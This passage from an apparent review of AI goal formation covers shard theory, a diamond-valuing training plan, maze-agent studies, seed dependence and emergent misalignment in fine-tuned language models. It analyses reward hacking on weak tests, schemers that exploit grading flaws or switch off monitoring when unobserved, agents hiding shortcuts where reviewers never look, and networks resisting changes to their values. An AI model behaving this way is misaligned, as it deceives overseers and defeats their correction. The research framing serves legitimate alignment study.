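where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weight of an absent feature does not change.

Let $\eta$ be 1 and let all the weights start at zero, so that $p$ is 0.5. If the network approaches a diamond and gets a reward of 1, the weights for "diamond" and "shiny" both rise to 0.5. If it then approaches a piece of glass and gets a reward of −1, only "shiny" is present, so its weight falls to about 0.12 while "diamond" stays at 0.5. Shininess gained weight from the first reward simply because it was present, even though it had played no part in the decision.

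For this reason Udell expects a learner to pick up many proxies at once. Any proxy that the learner can represent and that brings a little extra reward in training should gain some influence. Reward may also strengthen a random twitch, but twitching doesn't lead to further rewards, so it stays a minor habit. On this view, giving a learner a particular value is fairly easy, because the value only has to contribute to reward in training. Keeping the other proxies out would be much harder. Udell contrasts this with the view that a learner ends up with a single proxy drawn at random from those that fit the training, and with the view that it always ends up pursuing reward itself.

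More capable learners can also influence which of their values future rewards will strengthen. Udell describes a student who turns down a top law school, despite the money, because life there would strengthen an egotistical streak. The student makes this choice while other values still outweigh that streak. Most people likewise avoid heroin even though they know it acts strongly on their reward circuits, which would be puzzling if they simply pursued reward. Udell analyses such cases as a negotiation among shards.

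Udell admits the theory has gaps. For example, it does not explain why people get better with age at working out which of their past actions were mistakes, since growing wiser should not change what their primitive reward circuits strengthen. Udell thought the theory was "probably not going to pan out" but was worth pursuing, mainly because its rivals had so little support. It is much vaguer than Brown and Young's model because it does not specify how much influence each proxy gains.

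### A plan for teaching an AI to value diamonds

Turner worked out what the theory would mean for a developer by describing how to train an AI that makes a lot of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are far simpler than human values. The plan would count as a success even if the AI killed everyone, as long as it ended up making diamonds instead of pursuing some unrelated proxy. Turner offered the plan as a story with invented details, not as a forecast of how anyone will build advanced AI.

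The plan begins by pretraining a large network to predict images and other data, and then to imitate people moving around, including some who walk towards diamonds because they want them. By the end of pretraining, the network has a concept of a diamond and can control a robot body.

Reinforcement learning then rewards the network for approaching diamonds. Because a diamond is also a gem, a shiny thing and an object, these rewards could strengthen an attraction to gems, shiny things or objects in general. The developers therefore create distinguishing situations by replacing the diamond with a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object, and they penalise the network for approaching these. Turner imagines that developers would need to judge the network's behaviour between 50 and 1,000 times.

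This stage has to come before the network understands its own training. A network that understood it could approach diamonds just to keep training from changing its other values, and the rewards would then strengthen that motive instead of an attraction to diamonds. Turner expects an early network to be unable to do this, so its behaviour shows what attracts it.

The developers then train the network on harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each of which ends near a diamond. Because a diamond is present at every reward, Turner expects the diamond shard to grow more than shards for solving mazes or winning games. The developers also give the network a choice between two certain diamonds and a 50% chance of five. They penalise the first choice and reward the second, which pushes the network towards a goal of getting more diamonds on average.

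Eventually the network comes to understand how training changes it. If diamonds are still its main motive, it will want to preserve that motive, since a version of itself that cared less about diamonds would make fewer of them. By then it also has weaker shards for power, reward, games and human approval. Turner imagines the network resolving the conflicts among all its shards through a compromise in which diamonds dominate.

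Turner considers several parts of this unsolved. For example, a network that thought it was a robot might discover that it runs on a server farm, and it is unclear what "near a diamond" would then mean to it. The required order is also hard to arrange for a language model, which has usually trained on a lot of text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

### What imperfect labels teach

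The main objection to the plan is that people make mistakes when they hand out rewards. If they sometimes reward the network for approaching a convincing fake diamond, the goal "things that people will label as diamonds" fits the rewards better than "diamonds" does. The network may therefore learn to pursue whatever people will label as a diamond.

Defenders of shard theory replied that networks rarely learn the distant causes of their training data. People do not usually come to pursue activity in their own reward circuits, and being rewarded does not by itself teach anyone that these circuits exist. Early in training, the network already has a concept of a diamond but has had no exposure to the labelling process, so the diamond concept is much easier to connect to its actions.

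Critics answered that the network only needs to pick up a simple pattern in the mistakes, without modelling the whole process. In one well-known case, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and it learned to hold its gripper in front of the ball so that it looked like a grasp. Critics also pointed out that some errors are more harmful than others. If people forget to reward the network for 10% of uncut diamonds, it may come to slightly prefer cut ones. Rewarding it for fakes is worse, because this strengthens a motive that will later favour fakes.

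Pope agreed that something like this would happen, but expected the network to learn both motives. The two sides disagreed about how much a small advantage in training matters. Suppose people reward 1,000 approaches, 950 to real diamonds and 50 to fakes that fool them but not the network. "Diamond" was present for 950 of the rewards and "looks like a diamond" for all 1,000. If each reward adds one unit of strength, a real diamond, which has both features, attracts the network with a strength of 1,950 and a fake with a strength of 1,000, so the network clearly prefers real diamonds. If each reward instead multiplies a motive's strength by 1.1, "looks like a diamond" ends up about 117 times as strong as "diamond", and the network barely prefers real diamonds to fakes.

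Nobody knows which of these is closer to how large networks learn. The critics also thought that training could select the motive that best fits the labels even without compounding, because long training on varied data might eliminate every motive that fits them less well. This agrees with the proof by Friedl and colleagues that an agent behaving optimally according to an engineer's mistaken labels will report what the engineer believes. Turner's plan relies on training that stops well short of this optimum, or on a network that resists further changes once it values diamonds.

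Even with perfect labels, the plan rewards the network for being near diamonds but not for making them, so the network might not think of making any, or might even come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Developers could fix this by rewarding it for increasing the number of diamonds. Turner expected that a network that wanted to acquire diamonds would think of making them even without that reward.

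### Testing shard theory on a maze-solving mouse

In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the mouse agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had appeared at random within the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right of each maze, and the mouse had learned to reach it reliably. Turner's team placed the cheese anywhere in the maze and tried to predict when the mouse would go to it. They considered only mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner divide.

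Before he saw how the mouse behaved in such mazes, Turner predicted that it would tend to go to the top-right region and would search for cheese more strongly once there. He also proposed a test in advance. An agent whose goal is to reach cheese as soon as possible should respond to the number of steps to it, not the straight-line distance. But in training, the mouse had usually been rewarded when the cheese was visibly nearby. If cheese-seeking becomes more active in situations that resemble past rewards, the straight-line distance should affect the mouse's behavior even after allowing for the number of steps.

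The team fitted a statistical model to the mouse's behaviour in 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. Using four distances, the model correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 83.3% of the test mazes, whereas always guessing "yes" would have been right in 69.1%. The strongest influence was how close the cheese was to the top-right corner. In one maze the mouse took a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would not take a two-square detour for cheese further from the corner.

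The evidence on straight-line distance was weaker. Straight-line distance had a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, which makes their effects hard to separate. When the team repeated the analysis on about 5,200 mazes, leaving out straight-line distance lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. In another batch of mazes, leaving it out made no difference. The table compares the team's expectations with its findings.

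| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| The mouse tends to go to the top-right region and seeks cheese more strongly there | Well supported |
| Straight-line distance to the cheese matters in addition to the number of steps | Weakly supported |
| The mouse is more likely to choose cheese when the decision square is near the corner | The first analysis found the opposite, which later looked like a statistical artefact |
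| The mouse's goals are some combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the corner" | Too simple, as some of its behaviour fitted neither |

It is hard to tell how much credit shard theory deserves for the successes. Shortly before publishing the results, Turner invited readers to make their own predictions in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). Five readers estimated the probability that the network planned towards a single objective. Four put it at 10% or less, and the fifth at 80%. One reader gave a 90% chance that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the corner, and a 70% chance that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter with other factors held constant. The questionnaire did not include the team's own answers, so it cannot show that the theory predicted better than the readers did. The theory also did not determine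 which kind of distance should count as similar to past rewards, so Turner had to judge that himself.

Turner later argued that the results refute a confident version of the view that training selects the goals that earn the most reward. Just going to the top-right region would not have earned full reward in training, because the mouse still had to find the cheese there. This is a good argument against describing the mouse as having a single simple goal. But a mouse that went to the region first and then looked for cheese would have earned nearly full reward in training and ignored distant cheese in the tests. The results are therefore compatible with strong selection for reward, if the selected motives can depend on context.

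The team also found 11 channels, out of 128 at a layer about halfway through the network, that tracked the position of the cheese. The layer has more than 32,000 activations, and setting a single one in one of these channels to a high value could draw the mouse towards the corresponding place in the maze. This worked best for places towards the upper right. Turner roughly estimated that changing about 11 activations succeeded half the time for places at the top left and 14% of the time for those at the bottom right.

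These channels may represent only the cheese's location, and not how strongly the network pursues it. If so, changing them is like moving the cheese. Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, replied that different channels seemed to prompt cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each could feed a different motive. A later paper on the same network, by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), also concluded that it pursues several goals depending on context. But *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a follow-up study of an agent with several targets, reports that the agent selects among them through activity tied to regions of the maze, rather than through channels specialised for each target. Goals that depend on context therefore need not correspond to separate parts of the network, although the word "shard" might suggest that they do.

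### The behavioural selection model

The behavioural selection model asks a different question about the same process. It applies to "cognitive patterns", which are computations in an AI system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when training selects the behaviour it causes. To predict which patterns will control a system after training, a forecaster draws a causal graph of the outcomes that the system's actions can affect. One of these outcomes is that the pattern itself still has influence when the developers deploy the system. The forecaster then looks for the patterns $c$ with the highest

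$$S(c)=P(c\ \text{has influence in deployment}\mid c\ \text{guides actions in training}).$$

Three classes of pattern can score highly. Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want a close cause of it, such as reward. Schemers want influence in deployment as a means to something else. That could be almost any long-term goal, because more power makes nearly all of them easier to achieve. Kludges are collections of proxies that training happens to select. A kludge might include a drive to write special code that passes particular tests and a drive to tell users what they want to hear, but no interest in reward or power.

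If one way of behaving is selected more strongly than all others, then the most successful pattern of each class produces that behaviour. For example, if cheating earns more reward, the fitness-seeker cheats to get the reward, the schemer cheats to reach deployment with its goal intact, and the kludge cheats because its proxies favour cheating. Their scores $S(c)$ are equal, and training behaviour does not distinguish them.

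This limits what developers can achieve by adding distinguishing situations. Moving the cheese away from the corner penalises a corner-seeking mouse, but it would not penalise a fitness-seeker or schemer that understood its training, because either would see that reaching the cheese now earned the reward. Added situations can eliminate particular kludges, but they don't eliminate fitness-seekers or schemers, and may favour them if the situations become too varied for any fixed set of proxies to handle.

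Predicting which of the classes training will produce therefore requires considerations from outside the model. One is inductive bias, since a kludge may be easier to learn than a long-term plan. Another is shard theory. Turner expects reward-seeking to be a secondary motive, because a network forms values about things like diamonds before it has a concept of its own rewards. By the time it has that concept, the earlier values already guide most of its actions and receive most of the reinforcement. The result would be close to a kludge, but Turner's diamond plan describes how a kludge might develop into something more coherent.

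In the small network with the diamond and the glass, shininess gained influence from a reward although it had not caused the rewarded action. A forecaster who asked only which patterns had caused the selected behaviour would have missed this. But most of the error disappeared once the glass brought a penalty, and the selection model is meant to describe where such corrections eventually lead. Shard theory may therefore be the better guide to early or brief training, while the selection model may be better for training that continues until few improvements remain.

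### A coding agent rewarded for passing tests

Suppose a developer takes a pretrained language model and rewards it for writing code that passes a set of tests. Usually the model can pass only by solving the problem. In some tasks the tests are weak, and it can pass by returning the expected answers without computing them.

A forecaster applying shard theory would look at what the model was computing each time it passed. At first it mostly passes by working out what the user needs, so the rewards strengthen that, along with habits such as running the tests before finishing. Occasionally, perhaps after several failed attempts, it tries returning the tests' expected answers, and the reward strengthens that too. The theory predicts that the model will cheat mainly in situations like those where cheating was rewarded, such as when it can see the tests and has already failed a few times, and will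 otherwise keep trying to solve the user's problem. If its reasoning often mentioned the grader just before a reward, it should also develop a stronger motive to satisfy graders.

Under the selection model, the forecaster asks which behaviour earns the most reward overall. Here, that means cheating wherever it scores better and solving the problem where necessary. All three classes can produce this behaviour, so we can't infer the AI's motive from seeing it cheat. The classes' differences appear after training, as the table shows.

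| Situation after training | Fitness-seeker that wants reward | Schemer | Kludge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new flaw in the grading would allow cheating | Looks for the flaw and exploits it | Exploits it if that helps it keep or gain influence | Exploits it only if it resembles flaws met in training |
| Nobody will grade the work | Has little reason to do the work well | Uses the freedom to advance its long-term goal if it can do so safely | Keeps its habits, such as running the tests |
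| It could switch off the monitoring of its actions | Does so if this would bring more reward | Does so if it expects to get away with it and gain power | Has no particular reason to, unless training rewarded something similar |

According to shard theory, two models that submitted the same code and earned the same rewards could end up with different motives if one had been reasoning about the user and the other about the tests. The selection model also allows for this, since different patterns would have caused the code, but a forecaster using its scores would have no reason to predict one motive over the other. A developer could check shard theory's prediction by training both models and giving them tasks in which the tests conflict with what the user wants. If the models behaved alike, that would count against shard theory's emphasis on what was active when the models were rewarded.

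If the developer kept adding new kinds of weak test, the two theories' predictions would become more alike. The selection model would predict that training increasingly favours a general search for whatever scores well, since a fixed list of tricks would keep failing. Shard theory would predict something similar, because working out what the tests check would be one of the few computations present nearly every time the system was rewarded.

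### Motives that change through reflection and culture

Both theories predict motives mainly from rewards, but a system might also change its motives by thinking about them. Alex Mallen, who helped develop the behavioural selection model, concedes that it leaves out this influence, which may be the dominant one. Shard theory includes reflection, as the examples of the law student and the diamond-making AI show, but it doesn't predict which values will prevail when they conflict.

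Mallen makes a similar concession about culture. He attributes much of human motivation to cultural evolution, and expects the same to become true of AI systems once they are stable enough to take part in it. He thinks they aren't yet, because they tend to lose coherence over very long contexts and their errors build up. Better memory, more communication between copies of a model and learning during deployment could change this. Suppose many copies of the coding agent shared a file of advice, and one added that reviewers never check a certain folder. Other copies might start hiding their shortcuts there, although no reward had ever strengthened the habit. To predict that, a developer would need to know what the copies were passing on to one another as well as how they had been trained.

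## How much depends on the random seed

Developers choose the data, the reward and the order of training, but leave part of every training run to chance. If they trained the same network twice and changed only the random seed, would both copies learn the same proxy goal?

Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, then let them choose between a red line and a yellow gem. In several runs with different seeds, the agents generally went to the gem, which suggests that they had learned to favour colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examined this result with over 1,000 agents and over 10 million test episodes.

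Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. The agents saw a shrunken image of the maze, in which the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore built small mazes with pure-coloured objects that were always visible. This also cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training mazes. They then tested each agent in 1,000 new mazes.

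Most of these agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The first group seemed to care about shape and the second about colour, although both were trained with the same procedure.

### The channel behind the preference

The way computers store colour explains this. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel, and training does little to favour one over the other. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

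| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training target) | A line | A line |
| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |

An agent that relies on the green channel can't distinguish a green line from the training target, so it goes to the line. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see the green line, so it goes to the gem. We can explain both choices without assuming that either agent learned to pursue colour or shape as such.

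To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents in mazes with black backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, these agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. An agent that prefers the green line probably relies on the green channel, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. In a linear regression, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second ($R^2 = 0.56$).

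That relationship is fairly strong, but it leaves a lot unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about both colour and shape. In a further experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. A yellow line looks the same as a red one in that channel, so by this explanation the agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead they split about evenly, and the researchers could not say why.

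A forecaster who considered only colour and shape would have had the wrong list of candidate goals. Knowing how the images were stored could have led the forecaster to add the channels to the list, and might even have allowed them to predict a roughly even split between red and green. They still couldn't have predicted which channel a given agent would use.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) described this problem in general terms in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such models can behave very differently on other data. They contrast this with cases in which the training data reward the wrong behaviour, as when doctors have marked the skin around cancerous lesions with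 ink and a classifier learns to look for the ink. We would expect every run to show that kind of defect, whereas defects caused by underspecification can change from run to run.

Their simplest example involves no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ is the number of people who can still catch the disease, $N$ is the population, $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how long people stay infectious. Early on, nearly everyone can still catch it, so $S/N$ is about 1 and infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$. The early data reveal only this difference.

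Suppose infections are growing at 0.1 per day. People might stay infectious for $D=10$ days with $\beta=0.2$, or for $D=2$ days with $\beta=0.6$, since both give that growth rate. About 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 1.5% in the second. Many pairs of $\beta$ and $D$ fit, and the starting value of $D$ determines which one gradient descent settles on.

Neural networks show the same pattern. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in seed. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones, where average accuracy was only 19.7%. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

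In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found a much larger effect. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the pretrained language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On ordinary test sentences, they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Copies that failed seemed to rely on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows if it uses the same words.

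McCoy and colleagues used six main categories of sentence to test for shortcuts, and the copies were reasonably consistent in five of them. The seed therefore mattered a great deal for one shortcut and much less for the others. They also describe earlier work in which researchers trained 100 copies each of six types of network on data that fitted two rules equally well. Some types nearly always learned the same rule, while copies of other types split between the two. When a task is underspecified, then, the seed can affect which rule a network learns, but a strong enough inductive bias can still produce the same result in every run.

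Differences in accuracy between runs can also come from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test examples, so most of the variation came from which examples were in the test set. For the larger model, the figure fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so most of the variation reflected real differences between runs. Noise from the choice of test examples could not produce a range of 0% to 66.2%.

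### Seeds in language models

More recent work on language models shows that average scores can be stable while particular behaviours vary. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy, but their answers to individual multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

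A seed can also have effects that appear only after fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on statements about geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distances between them. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test combined cities from both groups.

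The models' pretraining losses were all within a 5% band, but their accuracy on the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 15 of the 278 models scored at least 0.30, and two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. Changing the seed for fine-tuning usually had much less effect than changing the seed for pretraining. Yang and Park also recombined the initial weights and data orders of ten runs. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with another data order, or how well its data order would do with other initial weights.

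Yang and Park attribute the differences to how each model had learned to represent the cities. When they trained two poor models to match a good model's internal representations, their accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match the good model's outputs gave no such improvement. This suggests that examining a model after pretraining could help a forecaster. On one simple measurement of this kind, seven of the 15 good models ranked in the top tenth, compared with the one or two expected by chance, but the other eight did not.

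Those experiments measured abilities, which may depend on the seed more or less than goals do. *Why2Speak* (2026) is more relevant to what models learn from a reward, because it repeats reinforcement learning with two different rewards, using three seeds for each. Under one of the rewards, the behavioural effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 across the three seeds. The differences between runs were larger than the differences between the rewards. A researcher who had trained only one model with each reward could easily have attributed a difference caused by the seed to the reward.

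In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, to see whether they would start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The effect was statistically significant on both seeds for two models and on only one seed for three others. In those three models, the measured effect had the same direction on both seeds, so the seed may have changed how strong the effect was rather than whether it occurred.

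Some evidence also suggests that larger models depend less on the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to the next word. Models with different seeds grew apart partway through training, then slowly became more alike again. Larger models became alike again faster, and smaller ones never fully did. But even when average scores are very stable across seeds, the effect of a change in training can switch direction. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline models with 3 billion parameters had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 on three seeds, yet the effect of an extra stage of training on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

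### High and low path dependence

The seed is one of several training details that could affect the final model. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to such details. In an earlier talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger considered training under both high and low path dependence because researchers understood inductive biases so poorly.

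With high path dependence, what a network learns early affects what it learns later. Suppose one run happens to learn proxy A first and another learns proxy B first. Either proxy earns most of the reward on its own, so learning the second would add little, and the two runs stay different. With low path dependence, later training replaces these early solutions, and both runs end with nearly the same one. The table shows what each case would mean for a forecaster.

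| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Another run with a new seed | May learn a different goal | Probably learns the same goal |
| A test of the model halfway through training | Good guide to the final model | Poor guide, because later training may replace what the test found |
| A small change early in training | May have a lasting effect | Probably has little effect on the final model |
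| What the forecaster needs to understand | The order in which the network learns things | Which finished solution training favours, for example because it is simple |

Low path dependence would make a goal easier to predict before training, and high path dependence would make it easier to predict partway through. However, Hebbar and Hubinger point out that consistency between runs and consistency over time might not be opposites. In the worst case for a forecaster, runs would differ from one another and each would also change late in training.

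Hebbar and Hubinger did not say which case is more realistic. Commenters on their post suggested that the answer depends on the training process, and later evidence supports this. Yang and Park's models differed between runs, and fine-tuning mostly did not remove the differences. The fine-tuned BERT models also fell into distinct groups. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the models that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words occupied separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. By contrast, in an attempt described in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) to get better-aligned models from one narrow fine-tuning task, changing the learning schedule produced no clearly better-aligned models with a similar or lower training loss, which suggests low path dependence in that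 case.

Path dependence can also come from the order of training stages, as in Brown and Young's mazes. But the developer chooses that order, so a forecaster can account for it in advance. The effect of a particular seed is much harder to work out without running the training.

### Predictable distributions and unpredictable individuals

Even if the seed can change which proxy a system learns, there is still a distribution of outcomes to predict. The other training parameters determine that distribution, and the seed selects one outcome from it. In the epidemic example, the starting value of $D$ determined each forecast, and D'Amour and colleagues found that changing the distribution of starting values changed the distribution of forecasts.

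Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared networks of different sizes in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They also found that, on some tasks, networks that differed only in seed fell into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. The distribution of results changed continuously with size, even when the results for individual seeds jumped suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that larger language models were more likely to succeed. A researcher who trained only one network of each size might have seen an unpredictable jump in performance even though the probability of success was rising steadily.

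We can separate what the seed contributes from what everything else contributes. Let $G$ be 1 if a run learns a certain proxy and 0 if it does not, and let $p$ be the probability of learning it given all the training parameters except the seed. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(G)=\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

The first term is the variation that comes from differences in the training set-up. The second is the variation between runs with the same set-up. Researchers can measure the second term only by repeating a set-up with several seeds, which Brown and Young did not do.

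Suppose half of all agents train in mazes where 90% of runs learn the proxy, and half in mazes where 30% do. The variance between set-ups is 0.09 and the average variance within them is 0.15, so the set-up accounts for 37.5% of the total. If developers trained 1,000 agents in the first kind of maze, a forecaster who knew the 90% figure would usually predict the number that learned the proxy to within about 20. But a prediction that a particular agent would learn it would be wrong one time in ten. Studying more agents would give a better estimate of the 90% figure but would not reduce this error.

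A forecast of the distribution of proxy goals across random seeds is enough for many purposes, such as comparing how often two set-ups produce a bad proxy. It is less reassuring when a bad outcome is rare and the developer will train only one model.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for such rare outcomes by training 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background, again changing only the seed. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair. Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still finding its way competently. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were pure red, green or blue. The researchers were likely to find some oddities by searching thousands of measurements, but a strong preference across 1,000 mazes is very unlikely to be a fluke of the test.

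One unusual agent in 512 barely affects the average, but the average matters less to the developer of a frontier model, which typically releases one trained model whose copies all have the same weights. If that model were the unusual one, every copy would share its goal. A forecast that gave this a probability of 1 in 512 could be accurate and still leave the developer with a serious problem. Even 100 trial runs would have about an 82% chance of missing an outcome this rare.

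Some outliers are easy to spot, such as the two among van der Wal and colleagues' 50 runs, which both had sudden spikes in their training loss. The agent that preferred the white gem was harder to spot because it was highly capable, and its developer would have noticed nothing unusual without offering it the right choice. Testing the finished model can reveal what a forecast made before training could not, and one choice can help predict another ($R^2$ = 0.56). But such predictions are least reliable for outliers, which by definition don't fit the usual pattern.

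## What language models learn from narrow training and flawed rewards

A forecaster who looks at a maze can list most of the likely proxies, because the maze contains a limited number of places and objects. The list for a language model is much harder to write. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. This effect is called emergent misalignment, and Schreiber and Goldstein later measured it with two seeds per model. Betley and colleagues published a version of their work in *Nature* in 2026. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered the effect by accident, so they had not predicted it even though they designed the training.

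### What insecure code taught the models

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two comparisons from the original work. Models trained to give secure code in reply to the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained to give the same insecure code to users who asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's program probably means harm, unlike someone who gives a teacher a flawed example.

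*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other teams have reproduced emergent misalignment in several families and sizes of model, even when fine-tuning adjusted only a tiny set of added weights. But the effect can depend on details that look irrelevant. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behaviour at first seemed to realign the models almost at once, mostly because of a difference in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

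Fine-tuning may cause some misalignment even when the training data is harmless. *Position* (2026), which argues that research of this kind needs stronger evidence, describes models fine-tuned on harmless preferences. When a model was trained on aesthetic preferences, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.88%) counted as misaligned. With scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 did (4.52%). Another team had found a rate of 4.01% after training on deliberately misaligned code. GPT-4o's rate after training on insecure code was about 20%, although the models differ too much for a close comparison. Many kinds of unusual fine-tuning may cause a little misalignment, but the larger effect in GPT-4o needs a further explanation.

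One possible explanation is inductive bias. A model could fit the insecure code by learning to be harmful only when it writes code, or by learning to be harmful in general. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the general version is easier to induce. If so, the training data fit both versions and the model learns the easier one, much as image classifiers learn to rely on colour.

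A model's internal activations before fine-tuning can also help predict how it will behave afterward. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* recorded a model's activations as it read each test question, before any narrow fine-tuning, and could predict from them how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. The paper also found that fine-tuning tended to shift the activations for training prompts and test questions in similar directions. This is encouraging, but such a predictor has to learn from models that have already been fine-tuned and tested, so it could not have predicted the first case, which Betley and colleagues found.

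### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

When harmful examples make up only part of the training data, as they usually do, a model can learn to misbehave only in contexts that resemble those examples. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. A GPT-4o model trained on a mixture with 20% fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It also behaved well when the researchers said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

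They call this conditional misalignment. The table shows its size in four experiments. The first row gives the rate for the fishing-trip question alone, and the others are averages over eight questions.

| Training | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes (GPT-4o) | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
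| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations (GPT-4o) | An instruction to answer as a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for a legitimate purpose (GPT-4.1) | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In the original comparison, giving a good reason for the insecure code seemed to prevent misalignment. The last row shows that in GPT-4.1 it made the misalignment partly depend on a cue. The same training and cue produced a rate of only 0.3% in GPT-4o, so a forecaster could not safely have assumed that one model's result would hold for the other.

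Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can reduce the training loss in two ways, by shifting a model's behaviour everywhere or by shifting it only when certain features are present. A toy version of this idea gives the probability of a misaligned answer as

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+wx)}},$$

where $x$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it does not. The number $b$ is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and $w$ is the extra tendency that the cue brings. Every misaligned training example contains the cue, so each one raises $b$ and $w$ equally. Benign examples lack the cue and lower only $b$.

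Suppose $b$ starts at −8 and $w$ at 0, and training on misaligned examples raises each by 6, so that $b+w$ reaches 4. The model then misbehaves 98% of the time with the cue and 12% of the time without it. If the developer now trains on benign examples until $b$ falls to −6, the model misbehaves only 0.2% of the time without the cue, but still 50% of the time with it. Mixing the two kinds of example from the start would have held $b$ near −8, so $w$ would have had to rise by the full 12. The model would then almost never misbehave without the cue, but would do so 98% of the time with it.

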